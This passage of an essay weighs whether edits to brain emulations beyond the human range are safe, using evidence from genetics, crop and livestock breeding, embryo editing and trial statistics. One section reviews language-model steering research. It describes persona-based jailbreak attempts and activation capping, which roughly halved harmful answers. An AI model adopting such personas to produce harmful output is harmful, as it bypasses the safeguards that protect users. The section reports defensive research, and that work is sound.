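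Additive effects make the result predictable, but it could still be bad. Suppose six parameter values each raise the cortex's excitability by one unit, and seizures begin at four units. People with one or two of these values are healthy, but an emulation with all six has an excitability of six units, even without any interaction between them. The total is far beyond the excitability of any healthy person, though each parameter is within its range. If effects are additive, the engineer should therefore check that the parameters' combined effect is within range, as well as each parameter.

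Judging by the evidence, whether a new trait combination counts as extrapolation probably depends on which parameters interact. Values that don't affect each other can be combined without precedent, as long as their joint results stay within range. For values that do interact, the engineer needs cases in which those particular values occurred together, not just separate records of each.

The number of cases she can expect depends on how many parameters interact. Suppose she has records of 100,000 healthy people, about as many as Bethlehem and colleagues pooled for their brain charts, and the parameters' values are unrelated. About ten people will be in the top 1 per cent on both of two parameters, enough for a first look at whether the combination does obvious harm. For three parameters, the expected number falls to 0.1, though about 100 people will be in the top 10 per cent on all three.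 For five, only about one person will be in the top 10 per cent on all of them. Human records could therefore support modest changes to two or three interacting parameters, but not to more unless the values tend to occur together.

Engineers don't yet know which of an emulation's parameters interact, so they can't tell whether six edits are six separate changes or one untested combination. Until they know, they should treat the edits as an untested combination.

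## What genetics and breeding show about new combinations and new extremes

Identical twins aside, almost certainly no two people have ever had the same combination of genetic variants. Each parent passes on one chromosome from each of 23 pairs, which allows 2²³, or about 8.4 million, different selections. A couple could therefore have about 70 trillion genetically different children, even before counting the extra variety created when paired chromosomes exchange pieces. Despite this variety, only about 3 per cent of babies have a major birth defect.

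But most births produce combinations of genetic variants close to ones that already worked. If the effects of variants add up and people choose partners at random, half of the genetic variance in a trait lies within families. Siblings then vary around their parents' average with an SD of about 0.7 genetic SDs, where a genetic SD is the spread in the population due to genes alone. Only about one child in 130 million would be 4 genetic SDs above the parents' average, so births are very poor evidence about large jumps.

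### Variants that work with many partners

One reason new mixtures usually work may be that sexual reproduction has already removed many of the variants that need particular partners. Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008), in *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, define mixability as a measure of how well a variant performs across different genetic combinations. In their calculations, selection in a sexual population favours mixability, even though sex keeps breaking up the best combinations.

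A made-up example shows how. Genes A and B have three variants each, all equally common. Together, A1 and B1 add 10 surviving offspring per thousand, but either adds only 1 with any other partner. All the other pairs add 7. Averaged over its possible partners, A1 adds 4, while A2 and A3 add 5 each. Without sex, parents pass on their pairs intact, and the descendants of A1B1 take over. Sex keeps separating A1 from B1 and usually pairs it with a poor partner, so A2 and A3 spread instead. The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex* (2010) illustrates the same reversal with the team's own simulations.

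The next question is whether a gene variant's success in the combinations that exist predicts its success in those that don't. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) simulated 2,000 organisms with up to 20 genes, each with two variants. With 16 genes there are 65,536 possible combinations. Each combination had a random chance of survival, adjusted so that one variant of the first gene did slightly better on average than the other, and the simulation ran for one generation of mating and selection.

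When the averages differed by about 1 per cent, the population tried 4.3 per cent of the combinations, and the better variant spread more than the other in 58 per cent of the runs, little more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. When the averages differed by 8 per cent or more, and the team removed the effect of chance on which parents bred, the better variant did so in 98 to 100 per cent of the runs. A small sample of combinations was therefore enough to show which variant was better across all of them.

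An engineer, however, needs to know how one chosen combination will turn out. In these simulations, survival chances averaged 0.7, with an SD of 0.15. If one variant is 8 per cent better on average, a random combination that includes it beats a random combination with the alternative only about 60 per cent of the time. Selection can almost always pick the better variant even though many combinations containing it are poor. The simulations also cover only variants already in the population, so they offer no support for a parameter value that no human has had.

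### Why most genetic variance is additive

*Sex, mixability, and modularity* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2010) goes further, arguing that sex is why genes have separate effects on fitness at all. If genes have largely separate effects on a trait, geneticists should be able to predict most of the differences between people in that trait by adding up the effects of their variants.

The effects of genetic variants on a trait can mostly be added together. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) reviewed evidence from people, livestock and laboratory animals. They concluded that additive effects typically account for more than half of the genetic variance in a trait, and often for nearly all of it.

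Hill and colleagues' human evidence comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genetic variants, and fraternal twins share half on average. If the variants' effects add up and growing up together doesn't make twins more alike, the correlation between identical twins should be twice that between fraternal twins. Interactions between variants would raise that ratio, because fraternal twins are unlikely to share every member of an interacting set. Across 86 traits in Australian twins, the average correlations were 0.58 and 0.29, exactly the expected ratio. Shared upbringing lowers the ratio and interactions raise it, so the two could be cancelling out, but Hill and colleagues think that unlikely. *Open problems in human trait genetics* also describes a 2015 analysis of virtually all twin studies published between 1958 and 2012 as strong evidence for the additive model.

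However, additive variance describes a population, and it can be large even when genes interact strongly. In one model that Hill and colleagues analyse, each copy of variant B raises a trait by one unit in people with two copies of variant C, has no effect in people with one copy of C, and lowers the trait by one unit in people with none. If B and C each make up half of the copies of their genes in the population, none of the variance is additive. If each makes up 90 per cent, 88 per cent of the variance is additive, because 81 per cent of people then have two copies of C and only 1 per cent have none. That figure is correct for the population, but an engineer who relied on it and gave B to someone without C would make the trait worse.

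Hill and colleagues expect most genetic variance to be additive even when genes interact, because most variants are either rare or nearly universal. This helps breeders predict the average offspring, but it means researchers can learn little from the variance about whether genes interact.

Huang and Mackay (2016), in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis*, argue that whichever kind of genetic effect is fitted first will appear to dominate, so we can't infer how genes act from the variance each kind explains. The usual method fits additive effects first and assigns only the remaining variance to interactions. They reversed the order for the heights of 5,497 people, pairing variants at random and letting the pairs' interactions explain as much as possible first. The interactions then seemed to explain a large part of the variation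 in height, even more than additive effects do under the usual method, though Huang and Mackay don't believe that random pairs of variants determine height. They also distinguish predicting a trait across generations, which the usual method does well, from predicting it in one individual with a known set of variants, which is the task an engineer faces.

Direct searches have so far found only a few interactions in people. Fu, Pazokitoroudi and colleagues (2025), in *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals of polygenic interaction effects*, used data on 291,273 people and 53 traits. They tested 15,601 variants that a first analysis had linked to the traits, to see whether each one's effect depended on the rest of the person's genome. They found 16 clear cases in 12 traits, all blood measures such as cholesterol and testosterone. In 15 of the 16, the interactions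 explained more of the trait's variation than the variant did by itself. The test reliably detects only interactions that account for at least about half a per cent of a trait's variation, so it could miss many smaller ones.

Experiments on yeast show more interaction, as expected, because crossing strains can make naturally rare variants common. *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation in yeast* attributes 43 per cent of the variation in traits to additive effects and 9 per cent to interactions between pairs of genes. In a newer study, *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, all genetic effects explained 95 to 99 per cent of the variation in ten traits, but additive effects alone explained only 38 to 76 per cent. Forsberg, Bloom and colleagues (2017), in *Accounting for genetic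 interactions improves modeling of individual quantitative trait phenotypes in yeast*, found networks of genes in which one gene's apparent effect depended heavily on how common the variants of the others were. Including the interactions often improved their predictions for particular combinations of variants.

Adding up effects is therefore a sensible first guess for modest changes within the human range. But hardly any of this evidence concerns people with an extreme number of favourable variants, because such people are so rare.

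### Maize and chickens far beyond their ancestors

Breeders have produced extreme animals and plants, and the longest-running example is in Illinois. In 1896 Cyril Hopkins, a chemist at the state university, measured the oil and protein in 163 ears of maize and began breeding from the ears that were highest and lowest in each. His successors continued for more than a hundred generations. Oil made up a little under 5 per cent of the original kernels, and about 6 per cent in the richest ear, but it eventually reached about 20 per cent in the high-oil line. Protein rose from about 11 per cent to around 30 per cent in the high-protein line.

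The founding ears already contained most of the favourable variants needed to produce plants far outside their own range, but each plant had only some of them. Selection brought these variants together, with help from new mutations, and produced viable maize three times as rich as the richest ear of 1896. The extreme lines are poor crops, however, because they yield much less than ordinary maize.

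Meat chickens have changed even faster. Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised chicken strains from 1957, 1978 and 2005 on the same feed. At eight weeks, the birds averaged about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms respectively. Meat chickens' legs and hearts have not kept up as well. Toby Knowles and colleagues (2008) assessed 51,000 chickens on British farms at around 40 days old and found that more than 27 per cent walked poorly and about 3 per cent could hardly walk. Genes are only part of the explanation, since lighting, feed and crowding also affected how well the birds walked. Fast-growing birds are also prone to ascites, in which the heart can't push enough blood through the lungs and fluid collects in the abdomen.

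Maize and chickens may also differ in how their genes combine. Hill and colleagues report that a cross between the high-oil and low-oil Illinois lines revealed many additive effects and almost no interactions between genes. A cross between chicken lines that breeders had long selected in different directions showed strong interactions affecting body weight, as did a cross of inbred mice. Hill and colleagues say they don't understand the difference. Nobody has done a comparable cross for human intelligence, so nobody knows whether it would show strong interactions.

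### Corrections that a single edit doesn't get

Over a century, the oil content of the Illinois line rose by an average of about 0.15 percentage points per generation, a small fraction of the difference between the original ears. Plants that couldn't germinate or set seed left no offspring, so each new increase started from plants that could still grow and reproduce with the earlier increases.

Other parts of the organism can adjust in the meantime. Suppose a chicken stays healthy as long as its muscles don't outgrow its heart by more than one unit. If breeding adds 0.2 units of muscle per generation, and the birds with the weakest hearts die before they breed, the heart can grow along with the muscles. After 50 generations the muscles may have grown by 10 units without the gap ever exceeding one. An engineer who adds the same 10 units at once creates a gap ten times the limit.

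A healthy animal with an extreme trait value shows that an animal can be healthy with that value, given the right changes elsewhere, but not that someone could reach it in one step.

Selection also corrects only faults that reduce reproduction or that breeders look for. Lameness persisted in chickens partly because a bird with bad legs could still gain weight profitably for six weeks. Breeders have since selected for sounder legs and better-oxygenated blood. They could do so because a lame chicken is easy to recognise. A gradual loss of judgement or a small shift in someone's desires would be much harder to select against.

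### The dispute over editing for intelligence

*Genetics and intelligence differences* summarises the view, accepted by most geneticists, that the heritability of traits comes from many genes of small effect. In a 2014 essay, *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, the physicist Stephen Hsu applied the additive model to human intelligence. He argued that perhaps 10,000 variants affect intelligence, and that someone with the favourable version of every one might be about 100 SD above average, which would mean an IQ of more than 1,000. Hsu doubted that IQ scores would have any meaning at that level, but he was confident that such a person would be far more able than anyone who has ever lived.

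The arithmetic is like that of tossing 10,000 coins. The average number of heads is 5,000 and the SD is 50, so 10,000 heads is 100 SD above average. If everyone ever born had tossed the coins once, the highest count would be about 5,340 and the lowest about 4,660, a range that covers about 7 per cent of the scale. Hsu's figure assumes that each extra head has the same effect at 9,999 as at 5,000.

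Population studies could easily miss a departure from this assumption. Suppose that someone whose variants add up to *x* SD above average really has an ability of

*x* − 0.02*x*².

The squared term represents the combined effect that a vast number of tiny interactions would have if each made one favourable variant slightly less useful in the presence of another. In an ordinary population it accounts for less than 0.1 per cent of the variance. At 2 SD the person loses 0.08 SD, which is too little for any test to detect. At 7 SD the result is still about 6 SD. But ability peaks at 12.5 SD when *x* is 25, is back to average when *x* is 50, and is 100 SD *below* average when *x* is 100. The curve is invented, and the true one might bend less, or bend the other way. Still, existing data can't distinguish the invented curve from a straight line, so they can't support a prediction of 100 SD. They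 support predictions close to the human range much better.

In 2025 advocates of heavily edited embryos again made their case in online proposals. Some who favour strong enhancement would aim for intelligence about 7 SD above the mean, close to what is probably the highest level anyone has ever had. The advocates say that editors need a very large set of genetic data and a way to make the edits, but don't need to understand how the genes work. They reject the objection that evolution must already have used up the easy gains, arguing that intelligence was still under selection in recent millennia, so many useful variants have not had time to spread.

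Critics raised statistical objections that apply even if every effect is additive. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a variant associated with high scores may only be near the one that matters, and editing it would then achieve nothing. Parents who pass on favourable variants may also provide a better education, which makes the variants' effects look larger than they are. Suppose a genetic score explains 10 per cent of the differences in IQ, a correlation of about 0.316. Raising an embryo's score by 10 SD should then add about 47 points (0.316 × 10 × 15). If only half of the association is a direct effect of the variants, the gain falls to about 24 points. Better data could fix these problems, but larger samples of ordinary people would do much less to show what happens at a score of 10 SD, because no ordinary person has one.

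Biological critics add that many of the remaining variants probably involve trade-offs or work well only in certain genetic backgrounds. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Epistasis and the Missing Heritability* (Hemani, Knott and Haley, 2013) gives theoretical support for the second point. In its models, most of the genetic variance that persists under selection is non-additive. If intelligence has long been under selection, its remaining variants could be less additive than average, although the twin evidence counts against a large difference.

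In 2025 Peter Visscher, one of Hill's co-authors in 2008, and colleagues published *Heritable polygenic editing* in *Nature*. They calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants in an embryo could in theory greatly reduce the risk of a disease. The paper covers diseases such as Alzheimer's, schizophrenia and diabetes, and risk factors such as cholesterol. It contains no forecast for intelligence, though people on both sides of the argument over intelligence cite it.

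Such calculations usually assume that the effects of variants add up to a hidden liability, and that people get a disease if their liability exceeds a threshold. If 5 per cent of people get the disease, the threshold is 1.64 SD above the average liability. Lowering an average person's liability by 1 SD cuts the risk from 5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. About one person in six already has a liability at least that low, so additivity has been reasonably tested over this range. It has been tested less for larger reductions, or for an embryo with a set of rare protective variants that no one has ever carried together.

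In a reply in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called embryo editing against disease unsafe and unproven. They pointed out that researchers often don't know which variant in a region causes the effect, and that a variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another. These objections would apply with more force to Hsu's edits, which would depart much further from ordinary human variation.

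### How an edited parameter differs from an inherited variant

Even if the advocates were right about embryos, an engineer couldn't apply their results directly to an adult emulation. A genetic variant alters a process that begins before birth and shapes millions of the brain's parameters together, rather than setting a parameter directly. The brain develops with those effects, whereas an edit changes a brain that has already developed.

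For the same reason, evidence that variants have additive effects isn't evidence that parameters do. Crabs breed successfully even though the ion channels in their neurons interact strongly, presumably because development and self-adjustment keep the channels in workable proportions whichever variants a crab inherits. If so, the additive effects that geneticists observe arise after these adjustments, which an engineer bypasses by setting the channels directly.

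Inherited variants have also survived extensive testing. A variant carried by a fifth of the world's people is present today in more than a billion people with different genetic backgrounds, and it has persisted through many generations in which carriers who died young or had no children didn't pass it on. Selection also acts on each new combination. Perhaps half of all human embryos die before birth, many because they have the wrong number of chromosomes, so healthy newborns are those left after the worst failures have died. The settings an engineer chooses for an emulation have had no comparable testing, even if each one matches a value measured in a healthy person.

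She could restore much of the analogy by editing a genome and simulating the growth of a brain from it. That would require a model of human development, which is at least as far off as a human emulation. It would also create a new person with their own childhood, leaving the person who had asked for a better memory unchanged.

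## What "unvalidated" means beyond the range, and whether the range can be extended in steps

A value with no precedent can still be compatible with life, as breeders showed when they produced the first maize with 20 per cent oil. Under the proposal, such a value in an emulation would count as unvalidated. That could mean that no healthy person has been recorded with the value, that the value would probably do harm, or that nobody can test it. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, but each needs its own evidence.

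Whether a value has been recorded depends on whom researchers have measured. The highest count among the 94 Danish brains was 32.0 billion neurons in the neocortex. If one more person joined that sample, each of the 95 would be equally likely to have the highest count, so the newcomer would have about a 1 in 95 chance of exceeding 32.0 billion. If Danes are typical, more than 80 million people alive today have more than 32 billion. A value of 33 billion is therefore outside the recorded range but almost certainly inside the human range. Hardly any ion-channel densities have been recorded, and even the original person's own values are missing, so the lack of a record can't by itself be a sign of danger.

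The absence of a value among healthy people becomes a sign of danger if the people who had it died young or were too ill to count as healthy. The best evidence comes from people near the edge of the range. Suppose 1 per cent of people with average values of some parameter have had a psychotic episode, and the rate is still 1 per cent at 2 SD and 3 SD above the mean. Then the data provide no evidence that 4 SD is dangerous. If the rates were 1, 3 and 9 per cent, an engineer should expect 4 SD to be worse.

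A trend can make the next step look safer than it is, though. In a region with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell gene protects its carrier, but a second copy causes a potentially fatal anaemia. Bostrom and Sandberg use the gene to show how natural selection can preserve a harmful variant, but it is also an example of a benefit that reverses at the next step. Disorders can make a change look more harmful than it is. Some children with abnormally large brains have epilepsy and intellectual disabilities, but the mutations that enlarge their brains also change how neurons grow and connect, so the size may not be the cause.

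Testing the value is much more feasible in emulations, which an engineer can copy, than in living people, because no ethics committee would approve a human trial.

### Limits that don't apply to an emulation

A parameter's range may end for reasons unrelated to the mind, as the changed tradeoffs that Bostrom and Sandberg describe show. For example, the birth canal or the energy supply may limit brain size. A newborn's brain uses about 60 per cent of the baby's energy, so a larger one would have competed with the mother for food. Evolution could have let more of the brain's growth happen after birth, but a longer childhood was far riskier for our ancestors than it is now. These limits do not apply to an emulation, so if they alone keep human brains from growing larger, the absence of larger brains is not evidence that they would think badly.

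Bostrom and Sandberg's evolutionary restrictions include a different kind of limit, which is on what biology can build. DNA codes only for proteins, which have to work in water with fairly weak chemical forces. Evolution therefore could not have made diamond tooth enamel or put silicon chips in a brain, however useful they might have been. An engineer could give an emulation a digital memory store, or a type of ion channel that no protein could form.

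They add that this answer works only if evolution couldn't have achieved the same effect by other means. Evolution couldn't have built a digital store, but it could have produced better memory, since some people have it. An engineer who adds a digital store to improve memory therefore still has to explain why everyone doesn't already have a better memory. They also warn that radical departures from nature raise separate questions about how the new part would work with the evolved ones.

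Evolution may also be slow or stuck. Bostrom and Sandberg give the example of a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent, which takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years, to spread from one in 10,000 copies of a gene to half of them. A good value could therefore be rare or absent because it hasn't had time to spread. The human appendix may be an example of getting stuck. People would probably have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become inflamed, so natural selection couldn't gradually eliminate it. Similarly, a brain parameter could have a better setting that evolution hasn't reached because the settings in between are worse.

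None of these answers guarantees that an enhancement will work. Bostrom and Sandberg point out that there may be more than one sufficient reason why a change didn't evolve. For example, each spike a neuron fires uses energy, which probably helps to keep average firing rates in the cortex low. An emulation doesn't have that problem, but doubling its firing rates could still cause seizures. The rest of the brain also evolved with low firing rates, and may depend on them even when energy no longer limits them.

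### Making everything faster or larger

Yudkowsky's main worry is that changing one part of the brain alone would put it out of proportion with the others. The economist Robin Hanson replied that one could change everything together. He thought it pretty obvious that speeding up every part by the same factor should work. He also thought it a good bet to add neurons in the same proportion everywhere, and then to search among different relative sizes for the regions. Evolution had clearly faced limits on the speed and number of a brain's parts, he argued, so he saw no obvious evolutionary reason to expect such changes to fail.

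Speeding up an emulation is the safer of the two. If a computer runs the whole emulation 1,000 times faster, every neuron still receives the same signals in the same order, and no parameter changes relative to any other. One objection to Hanson was that brains have no central clock and keep time through the firing of neurons. They learn to connect events that happen within a certain interval, so a faster brain may learn badly from the real world. This problem comes from contact with the real world, where a visitor's two-second pause would feel like 33 minutes to the emulation. The emulation wouldn't notice a difference in a simulated world that ran equally fast.

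Adding neurons in equal proportion is harder, because it is unclear what it would mean. Another critic of easy enlargement asked whether every neuron should become two, connected in the same way. Suppose that a neuron receives signals *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on through synapses of strength *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. Its total input is

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

If the engineer duplicates every neuron and connects each copy to both copies of its old partners, each neuron's total input doubles and the brain becomes far too excitable. She can restore normal input by halving the strength of every synapse, but the enlarged brain then computes exactly what the old one did, with twice as many neurons and four times as many synapses. It might gain a little precision, because averaging two neurons with independent noise cuts the noise by about 30 per cent. Any larger gain would have to come from learning, as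 the copies gradually developed different functions.

She also can't keep every proportion the same. If each neuron keeps its old number of synapses, it connects to half as large a share of the brain as before, and it would need twice as many synapses to keep its old share.

Naturally large brains also have different proportions from small ones. *Normative brain size variation and brain shape in humans* (Reardon et al., 2018) used scans of more than 3,000 people and found that larger brains devote relatively more of their surface to networks in the frontal and parietal lobes, and less to sensory, motor and limbic areas. An engineer who wants a brain somewhat beyond the human range would probably do better to continue this trend than to enlarge every region equally. This would still be an extrapolation, but it would start from proportions found in living people.

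### Pushing a language model past its usual range

Researchers can use language models to observe what happens when an internal quantity leaves its usual range. As a model processes text, it computes thousands of numbers at each layer, called activations. Some directions in the space of activations correspond to recognisable concepts or styles. Steering means pushing the activations along one of these directions while the model runs.

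Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when a text concerned the Golden Gate Bridge. They held it at ten times the highest value they had observed. The model's answers remained fluent, but it claimed to be the bridge when asked about its physical form, which is a different effect from simply knowing more about bridges.

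In *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues measured how damage grows with steering strength. They steered the same model along 29 directions related to social bias and political views, at strengths from −20 to 20. Between about −5 and 5, steering changed the model's answers on those subjects with little effect on its general knowledge. Stronger steering lowered its scores on a standard knowledge test. Even between −5 and 5, some directions had side effects. For example, steering along one related to gender bias also shifted the model's measured bias about age.

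A person with an edited brain might not notice that anything was wrong, which also has a loose parallel in language models. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) inserted the activation pattern of a concept into a model and asked whether it detected an injected thought. At the best strength and layer, Claude Opus 4.1 correctly reported an injected thought about 20 per cent of the time. It usually missed weaker insertions, and stronger ones produced confused or garbled answers.

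The experiment closest to the proposal is *The Assistant Axis* (2026), by Christina Lu and colleagues. They had three open models play 275 roles, recorded the activations, and found the main direction along which the roles differed. It ran from the models' usual helpful assistant at one end to characters such as ghosts and mystics at the other. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them more likely to take on other identities, and strong steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Models also drifted that way without steering during emotional conversations and discussions of their own nature, while conversations about programming kept them near the assistant end.

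The team then held the activations within their normal range, a method they call activation capping. If *v* is the direction of the axis, with length 1, and *h* is the list of activations, then *h·v* measures how far along the axis the model is. The researchers chose a minimum, *τ*, from the values they saw in ordinary use. Whenever *h·v* fell below *τ*, they replaced *h* with

*h* + (*τ* − *h·v*)*v*,

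which brings the value back up to *τ* and leaves every other direction alone. With a minimum of 10, for instance, a value of 6 would become 10, and a value of 12 would stay at 12. On some 1,100 attempts to talk the models into harmful answers by assigning them a persona, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by roughly half. Scores on tests of general ability hardly changed.

This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a system is robust mainly under the conditions that shaped it. It also shows that being within one range guarantees little, because about half of the harmful answers remained even when the models were inside it.

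The comparison with emulations is limited, partly because an activation is a passing state, more like a neuron's firing rate than its density of ion channels. Lu and colleagues also took the normal range from the same model's ordinary behaviour, whereas the proposal takes it from other people's brains. Their result therefore applies better to keeping a person within her own usual range than to copying values from exceptional thinkers. They also chose a direction they already had reason to think important, while an engineer with 86 trillion parameters would rarely know which ones to watch. Finally, the steering experiments test sudden changes without correction, and a steered model has no chance to adjust to them, as a brain with working plasticity might. Training also moves a network's weights to values they have never had, but often with good results, because each change responds to measured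 errors.

### What trials on copies can establish

An engineer can make 300 copies of an emulation, edit them all and watch what happens, which nobody can do with a patient. If the edit makes a share *p* of copies fail, and the trials are independent, the chance that none of the 300 fails is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if no copy fails, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. After *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate at the same confidence is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to one in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

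Unedited copies may break down too, which makes the question harder. Suppose 1 per cent of them do so within a year, and the edit raises that to 2 per cent. Among 300 edited copies she should expect six breakdowns instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. She would need about 2,300 edited and 2,300 unedited copies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

The arithmetic also depends on the 300 copies being independent. If the computer is deterministic and every copy receives the same input, they will all do the same thing, and the 300 runs will count as one trial. If she varies what the copies experience, giving some a bereavement and others a stressful job, she learns how this person responds to the edit in different circumstances. That is what she needs to know if she wants to edit only this person. Results from other people would be less useful because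 their brains are different.

But she can't conclude that the edit is safe for everyone. At the usual level of confidence, one unharmed person shows only that the edit would harm no more than 95 per cent of people. If she instead tests ten copies each of 30 people, and whether the edit does harm depends entirely on the person, the 300 trials count as 30. If no copy is harmed, the upper limit on the share of people harmed is then 9.5 per cent, not 1 per cent.

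Trials can also miss slow faults because they end too soon. If an edit gives each copy a steady 10 per cent risk of psychosis per year, 300 copies running for a month have about a 93 per cent chance of producing at least one case. Many short trials can therefore replace a long one when the risk is constant. But if the illness never begins before the sixth month, a month-long trial will miss it however many copies it includes, and only a longer trial can detect it. Thirty years of life would take about 110 days at 100 times normal speed, but 3,600 years at the speed of the Fudan simulation.

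Such trials could also be cruel. Three hundred copies living for 30 years each would have 9,000 years of experience in total, some of it perhaps psychotic. Yudkowsky describes a failed version as "being murdered or suspended to disk" before a backup replaces it. A reader objected that restoring someone soon after a bad change is more like wasting a day and forgetting it. That objection is fair for trials that last a day, but weak for the 30-year trials that could find slow faults.

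### Many moderate steps

Even with good tests, an engineer might hesitate to go far beyond the range at once. In reply to Agar's case for only moderate enhancement, Brennan argues for getting there gradually. He imagines a society that enhances itself moderately and keeps its values, identities and moral standing. The raised abilities eventually become the norm. Another enhancement is then moderate relative to that norm, so Agar's own standard allows it. After enough generations, the society's members are radically enhanced by our standards, although nobody has lived through a radical change.

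There is an obvious difficulty with children. A baby born late in the process starts out unenhanced, and needs all the earlier enhancements plus the newest one. For that baby the total change is radical. Brennan responds with three caveats:

1. Any new enhancement must have a moderate effect relative to the person's own baseline.
2. The baseline comes from measurements at the age of two or later.
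3. Some enhancements must take place before birth or in early childhood, so that the change from the baseline stays moderate.

The idea is that a very young child has only a rudimentary identity and hardly any memories to lose. Most people remember nothing from before age three.

Another objection is that groups that refuse every enhancement would fall behind. Brennan accepts this, arguing that no technology has ever had everyone's consent. If some of them later want to catch up, he would allow a radical enhancement case by case, with safeguards like those for voluntary euthanasia, because the earlier self may not survive it. But he thinks society as a whole must stop if the only available next step is a radical one.

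He also considers deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Some patients develop new dispositions and wonder whether these come from themselves or from the device. Brennan replies that people who seek an enhancement want their minds to change and can prepare for it, though he admits that the evidence for this doesn't yet exist. His reply seems weaker for changes nobody intended, which should worry an engineer most.

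It may also be impossible to say when moderate steps add up to a radical enhancement, just as nobody can say how many grains of sand make a heap. Brennan offers some typical signs, such as a change in moral status or enhanced and unenhanced people being unable to relate to each other. One of his examples is useful for the proposal because it shows that a value can be well outside the human range and still make little difference to who someone is. He puts the record for a standing vertical jump at 5.4 feet. No ordinary human could jump 10 feet, but an enhancement that let someone do so wouldn't seem especially radical.

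His argument does not apply well to emulations. He counts mind uploading itself as a radical enhancement, so an ordinary adult who became an emulation would break his rule before anyone changed a parameter. His third caveat would not cover her, because her childhood is already over. He also expects physical and biological limits to prevent repeated enhancement from causing runaway growth in intelligence, but he makes an exception for uploading.

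The pace would also be different. He allows about one set of enhancements per generation, which gives scientists time to look for problems and society time to change its mind. At 25 years per generation, 50 steps would take 1,250 years, while an engineer with a fast emulation might try 50 steps in one year.

### Faults that accumulate

Brennan's steps mainly protect identity and social relations. They would make people safer only if somebody found the faults from one step before taking the next. Brennan concedes that long intervals don't rule out an unknown tipping point, though he thinks the risk is low. Suppose one step in ten introduces a fault, and tests catch 80 per cent of faults. Each step then has a 2 per cent chance of leaving an undetected fault. Over 50 steps, the chance of at least one undetected fault is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

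To keep the total risk below 5 per cent over 50 steps, the risk per step has to be about 0.1 per cent or less. If one step in ten introduces a fault, tests must catch 99 per cent of those faults. This is harder when a fault rarely does damage. In 300 independent trials, a fault that harms 1 per cent of copies has about a 5 per cent chance of going undetected, while one that harms 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance.

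Taking smaller steps lowers the total risk if the risk of each step rises faster than its size, but not if the risk depends only on the total distance. In that case, ten steps, each five times as large, carry the same 64 per cent risk as 50 small ones. Suppose instead that the risk rises with the square of the step's size, so that a step five times as large is 25 times as risky. Each of the ten large steps then has a 50 per cent chance of leaving a fault, and the chance of at least one fault is 99.9 per cent. The risk might well rise this way in a brain that can retune itself, since it could adjust to small changes but not to large ones. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested enlarging the frontal cortex slightly, letting the brain adapt, and enlarging it again a few years later. Yudkowsky would expect each change to leave the brain less able to tolerate the next.

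An engineer could find out which of them is right about a particular emulation by measuring how much stress it can take, as Marder's group did when they heated crabs' stomach circuits. Suppose unedited copies begin to hallucinate after five nights without sleep. If edited copies also last five nights at every step, the brain is probably recovering its tolerance. If they last five nights at the first step, four and a half at the second and four at the third, the engineer has a warning before anyone falls ill in ordinary life.

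Treating each step as the new norm can also hide a slow decline. Suppose that every step lowers people's ability to cope with stress by 0.05 SD. If an engineer compares 300 emulations from each step with 300 from the step before, she has only about a 9 per cent chance of finding a significant difference each time, compared with 5 per cent if nothing had changed. After 50 steps the loss is 2.5 SD, which would be obvious in a comparison with the original. A human society couldn't make that comparison after a thousand years of enhancement, because its unenhanced ancestors would be dead, but an engineer could keep unedited copies of the emulations and test against them at every step.

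Even with perfect detection, someone who accepts only safe improvements won't reach a better setting that lies beyond a stretch of worse ones, as with the appendix. Changing several parameters together can sometimes avoid the worse settings. For example, the made-up circuit whose two parameters must multiply to about 1 could safely reach (4, 0.25) this way, even though that is outside the range of both healthy people.

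### Whether a success extends the human range

Suppose an engineer does everything right, and an emulation with a parameter 5 SD above the human mean lives for 30 subjective years in good health. She might then say that the human range extends to 5 SD. The next emulation could have the parameter set at 5 SD without leaving the range, and after another careful step, a later one could have it at 6 SD. On this view, the proposal would not permanently forbid any value, but would only require people to go slowly.

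One success would permit too many untested combinations of settings. The record would contain a value of 5 SD in one brain, along with all of that brain's other settings. Anyone who checked each setting's range separately could copy the value into a different person's emulation, where it might clash with the rest. The hull test would be no better, because adding one extreme point also adds every straight line between it and each person on record, so a vast number of untested mixtures would count as "interpolation" after a single healthy emulation.

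The success would also be little evidence that the same value is safe in a biological person, because the emulation didn't have a body's limits and its engineer may have adjusted dozens of other settings to make the new value work.

Keeping a separate record for emulations therefore makes more sense. Each entry would need to list the person the emulation came from, the complete settings, the speed and surroundings in which it ran, how long it ran, and which harms the testers looked for. The record would have to include failures as well as healthy cases. Thirty entries from copies of one physicist should count as evidence about that physicist.

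At first this record would be far smaller than the human one, but even then engineers could read an emulation's parameters exactly and would know what happened after someone changed a value. With enough emulations of enough different people, they might trust a tested setting outside the human range more than an untested combination inside it.

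## Whether staying in the range keeps an emulation's motives trustworthy

Doctors call people healthy when their bodies and minds work properly, and many dishonest people are healthy in that sense. So if an edited emulation lives for 30 subjective years without a seizure or a psychotic episode, its engineer can add it to the record of healthy cases, but she still doesn't know whether to trust it to run a bank or a laboratory that edits other emulations.

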